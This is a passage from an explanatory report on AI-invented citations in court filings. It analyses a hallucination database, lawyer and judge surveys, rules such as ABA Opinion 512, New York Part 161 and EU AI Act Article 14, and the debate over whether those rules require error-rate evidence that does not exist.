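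No one counts the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked successfully, so the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The 2,300 failures would be 0.23% of a million AI-assisted filings, or 2.3% of 100,000.

For the same reason, the growth in cases is hard to interpret. Charlotin's data include eight times as many hallucinations in court filings over the past year as over the year before. More people may be using AI, they may be checking its output less, or judges and opponents may be looking harder for errors. The Straits Times also reports that most of the faulty documents came from general chatbots, especially ChatGPT, and that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable. But a count of failures is not enough to compare reliability. If ten times as many people draft with ChatGPT as with a legal product, ChatGPT will produce more failures even at the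 same error rate. The tests of commercial products described earlier are better evidence of which tools are more reliable.

The database still provides good examples of the kinds of error that reach courts, and an office can use them to plan its own checks.

### What lawyers report and what they do

Surveys give a rough idea of how common AI is in legal work. Williams collects several:

| Group | Result | Type of evidence |
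|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | Use of generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, to 2025 | Own report |
| Legal organisations | About 40% used it across the organisation in 2026 | Own report |
| Law firms | Nearly half had no AI policy, and most respondents had no training in generative AI | Own report |
| In-house legal leaders | 83% could not measure whether their AI spending was working (2026) | Own report |
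| 112 federal judges | Over 60% used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research | Own report |
| 1,600 federal civil complaints | Text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026 | Software analysis of filings |

The first two rows measure different things, so they don't show a rise from 26% to 40%. Legal aid surveys are also hard to compare. In a 2024 Illinois survey, 90% of legal aid staff reported little or no AI use, while 74% reported using AI in a survey a year later. Different organisations ran the two surveys, and part of the jump may come from who answered and how the question was worded.

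Only the last row records behaviour, and it measures AI use rather than checking, since a lawyer may have verified every line that a model wrote. Detection software also makes mistakes. None of the figures measures how often lawyers open the cases that an AI tool cites. In the earlier sections, the closest evidence on checking came from Indian law students, who rated their own habits.

Court records suggest that such ratings would be too favourable. Feldman told the judge that he did a second check when he wrote "an actual brief", then admitted that he had not done one for the brief in question. Some lawyers at Goldberg Segalla had published articles warning against unverified AI output, including the partner who used ChatGPT without checking it. She said she had known about hallucinations but not that ChatGPT could make up a case name and reference. These are only a few lawyers, selected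 because they failed, but their accounts show that a person can know the rule, and even warn others about it, without following it.

A firm can examine filed briefs to learn whether its lawyers check citations. Every quarter, it could pick ten briefs at random and have someone who did not work on them recheck five citations in each. Fifty citations are too few to give a precise error rate, but they would reveal a widespread habit of not checking, which a questionnaire might miss.

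The share of firms with a policy or a training programme is an even weaker measure of checking, because the firms in *Jordan*, *Martin* and *Withers* would all have said they had a policy.

### What the rules require

Professional rules on AI mostly restate older duties. The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024 to explain how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. New York's court system adopted Part 161 of its rules in March 2026. Florida's newer rule concerns the signature on a filing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight and mainly places duties on companies that make AI systems.

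| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | US lawyers, as guidance | Understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", and verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task | Issued in 2024 |
| New York Part 161, model rule | Lawyers and self-represented parties, if the judge adopts it | Understand the tool, "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it has no invented material | In effect since 1 June 2026 |
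| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Everyone who signs a filing in the state's courts | Certify that someone has verified any AI-generated content for accuracy | In effect since 15 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, including some that courts use | Design the system so that people can understand its limits and override or stop it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

Part 161 allows AI and lets each judge decide whether to adopt the model rule, so anyone filing in New York has to check the judge's own rules. Whether the judge has adopted the model rule makes only a limited difference, because an older New York rule already treats every signature as a certification, including that of a party without a lawyer.

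Of the four, only Opinion 512 describes when a user may check less. It permits less verification if earlier tests of the tool give the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". It also lets her draw on the knowledge of others who understand the tool.

New York treats its own court staff more strictly. A 2025 policy states that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations and analysis. The court system also approves particular tools, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is accurate. Approval by a lawyer's own IT department is not a sign of accuracy either.

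The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers AI that helps a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, as well as similar tools for arbitration and mediation. A law firm's own research assistant or contract-review tool normally falls outside it. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to trained and competent people. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

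Local court requirements on AI use change quickly. Mondaq counts 797 court orders about AI in filings, and some federal courts require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. A lawyer should check the court's rules and the judge's own orders before each filing, because even an accurate brief can break a disclosure rule.

### Whether the rules ask for evidence that nobody has

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, studied the rules, reports and training materials that govern AI in the state's courts. He argues that lawyers who follow them would have to rely on evidence that does not exist. Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. To apply it, a lawyer would need error rates for that tool and task. The lawyer would also need evidence on the severity and detection of errors, which existing studies lack.

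The documents he studied show the problem. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether it is acceptable. The state bar association acknowledges that independent benchmarks are unavailable, yet tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Legal aid offices are supposed to establish their own error rates. One New York judge ran improvised tests of an AI tool while deciding a case.

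Williams argues that without evidence, institutions fall back on policies, training, small pilots and a signature that certifies a review. These procedures are easy to audit and create an "illusion of diligence". He cites *Withers* as an example because the firm's policy required verification but did not specify how much checking the tool and task needed.

A lawyer can check citations without knowing the tool's error rate, by opening each case, finding the quotation and reading the passage. She has to do this whether the tool invents 1% of its citations or 30%, because the court will judge the brief in front of it. Williams concedes that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tool support, although the checkers described earlier miss too many errors to replace reading the cases.

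The court records support this reply. Feldman did not need a benchmark to discover that a page belonged to a criminal appeal. Wilkins had better evidence than any published error rate, because his clerk had found false quotations in the draft itself. In *Withers*, too, it was plain that every citation needed to be verified. The lawyer there seems not to have followed the policy, and more data about the tool would probably not have changed that.

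Williams's argument is much stronger for work that nobody can check completely at a reasonable cost, such as the 4,000 answers in the earlier contract review. A lawyer needs error rates to decide which of those answers to check. Cases that a research tool fails to find raise the same difficulty. The New York City bar advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own. Their research can reveal omissions even if they don't know the tool's error rate, but it takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

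He lists the choices a lawyer has when checking a tool's output takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, or redo all the tool's work. She can check what is practical and accept the remaining risk, for which she stays responsible. Or she can break the task up and use the tool only for parts where she knows it is reliable and can check its output. The last choice is usually the most useful. For example, a tool could extract the notice periods from 200 contracts and quote the clause beside each one, while a lawyer decides which are enforceable.

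Firms can also measure error rates on their own work, as in the test of 100 questions described earlier. Williams objects that such tests are small, use different methods and stay private, so every office has to start over. He is right that this is wasteful, because ten legal aid offices using the same tool for the same letters would learn far more from one shared test than from ten separate tests. But even a small test can give a firm enough reason to check more or to stop using the tool for that task.

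Better benchmarks and a duty to read do little for people without a lawyer. They can check whether a case exists, and often whether a quotation is accurate, but deciding whether the decision supports their argument takes legal training. Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. A court could help more by naming tasks for which the public should not use general chatbots, as New York has done for its own staff, and by giving people somewhere to ask about a citation they don't understand.
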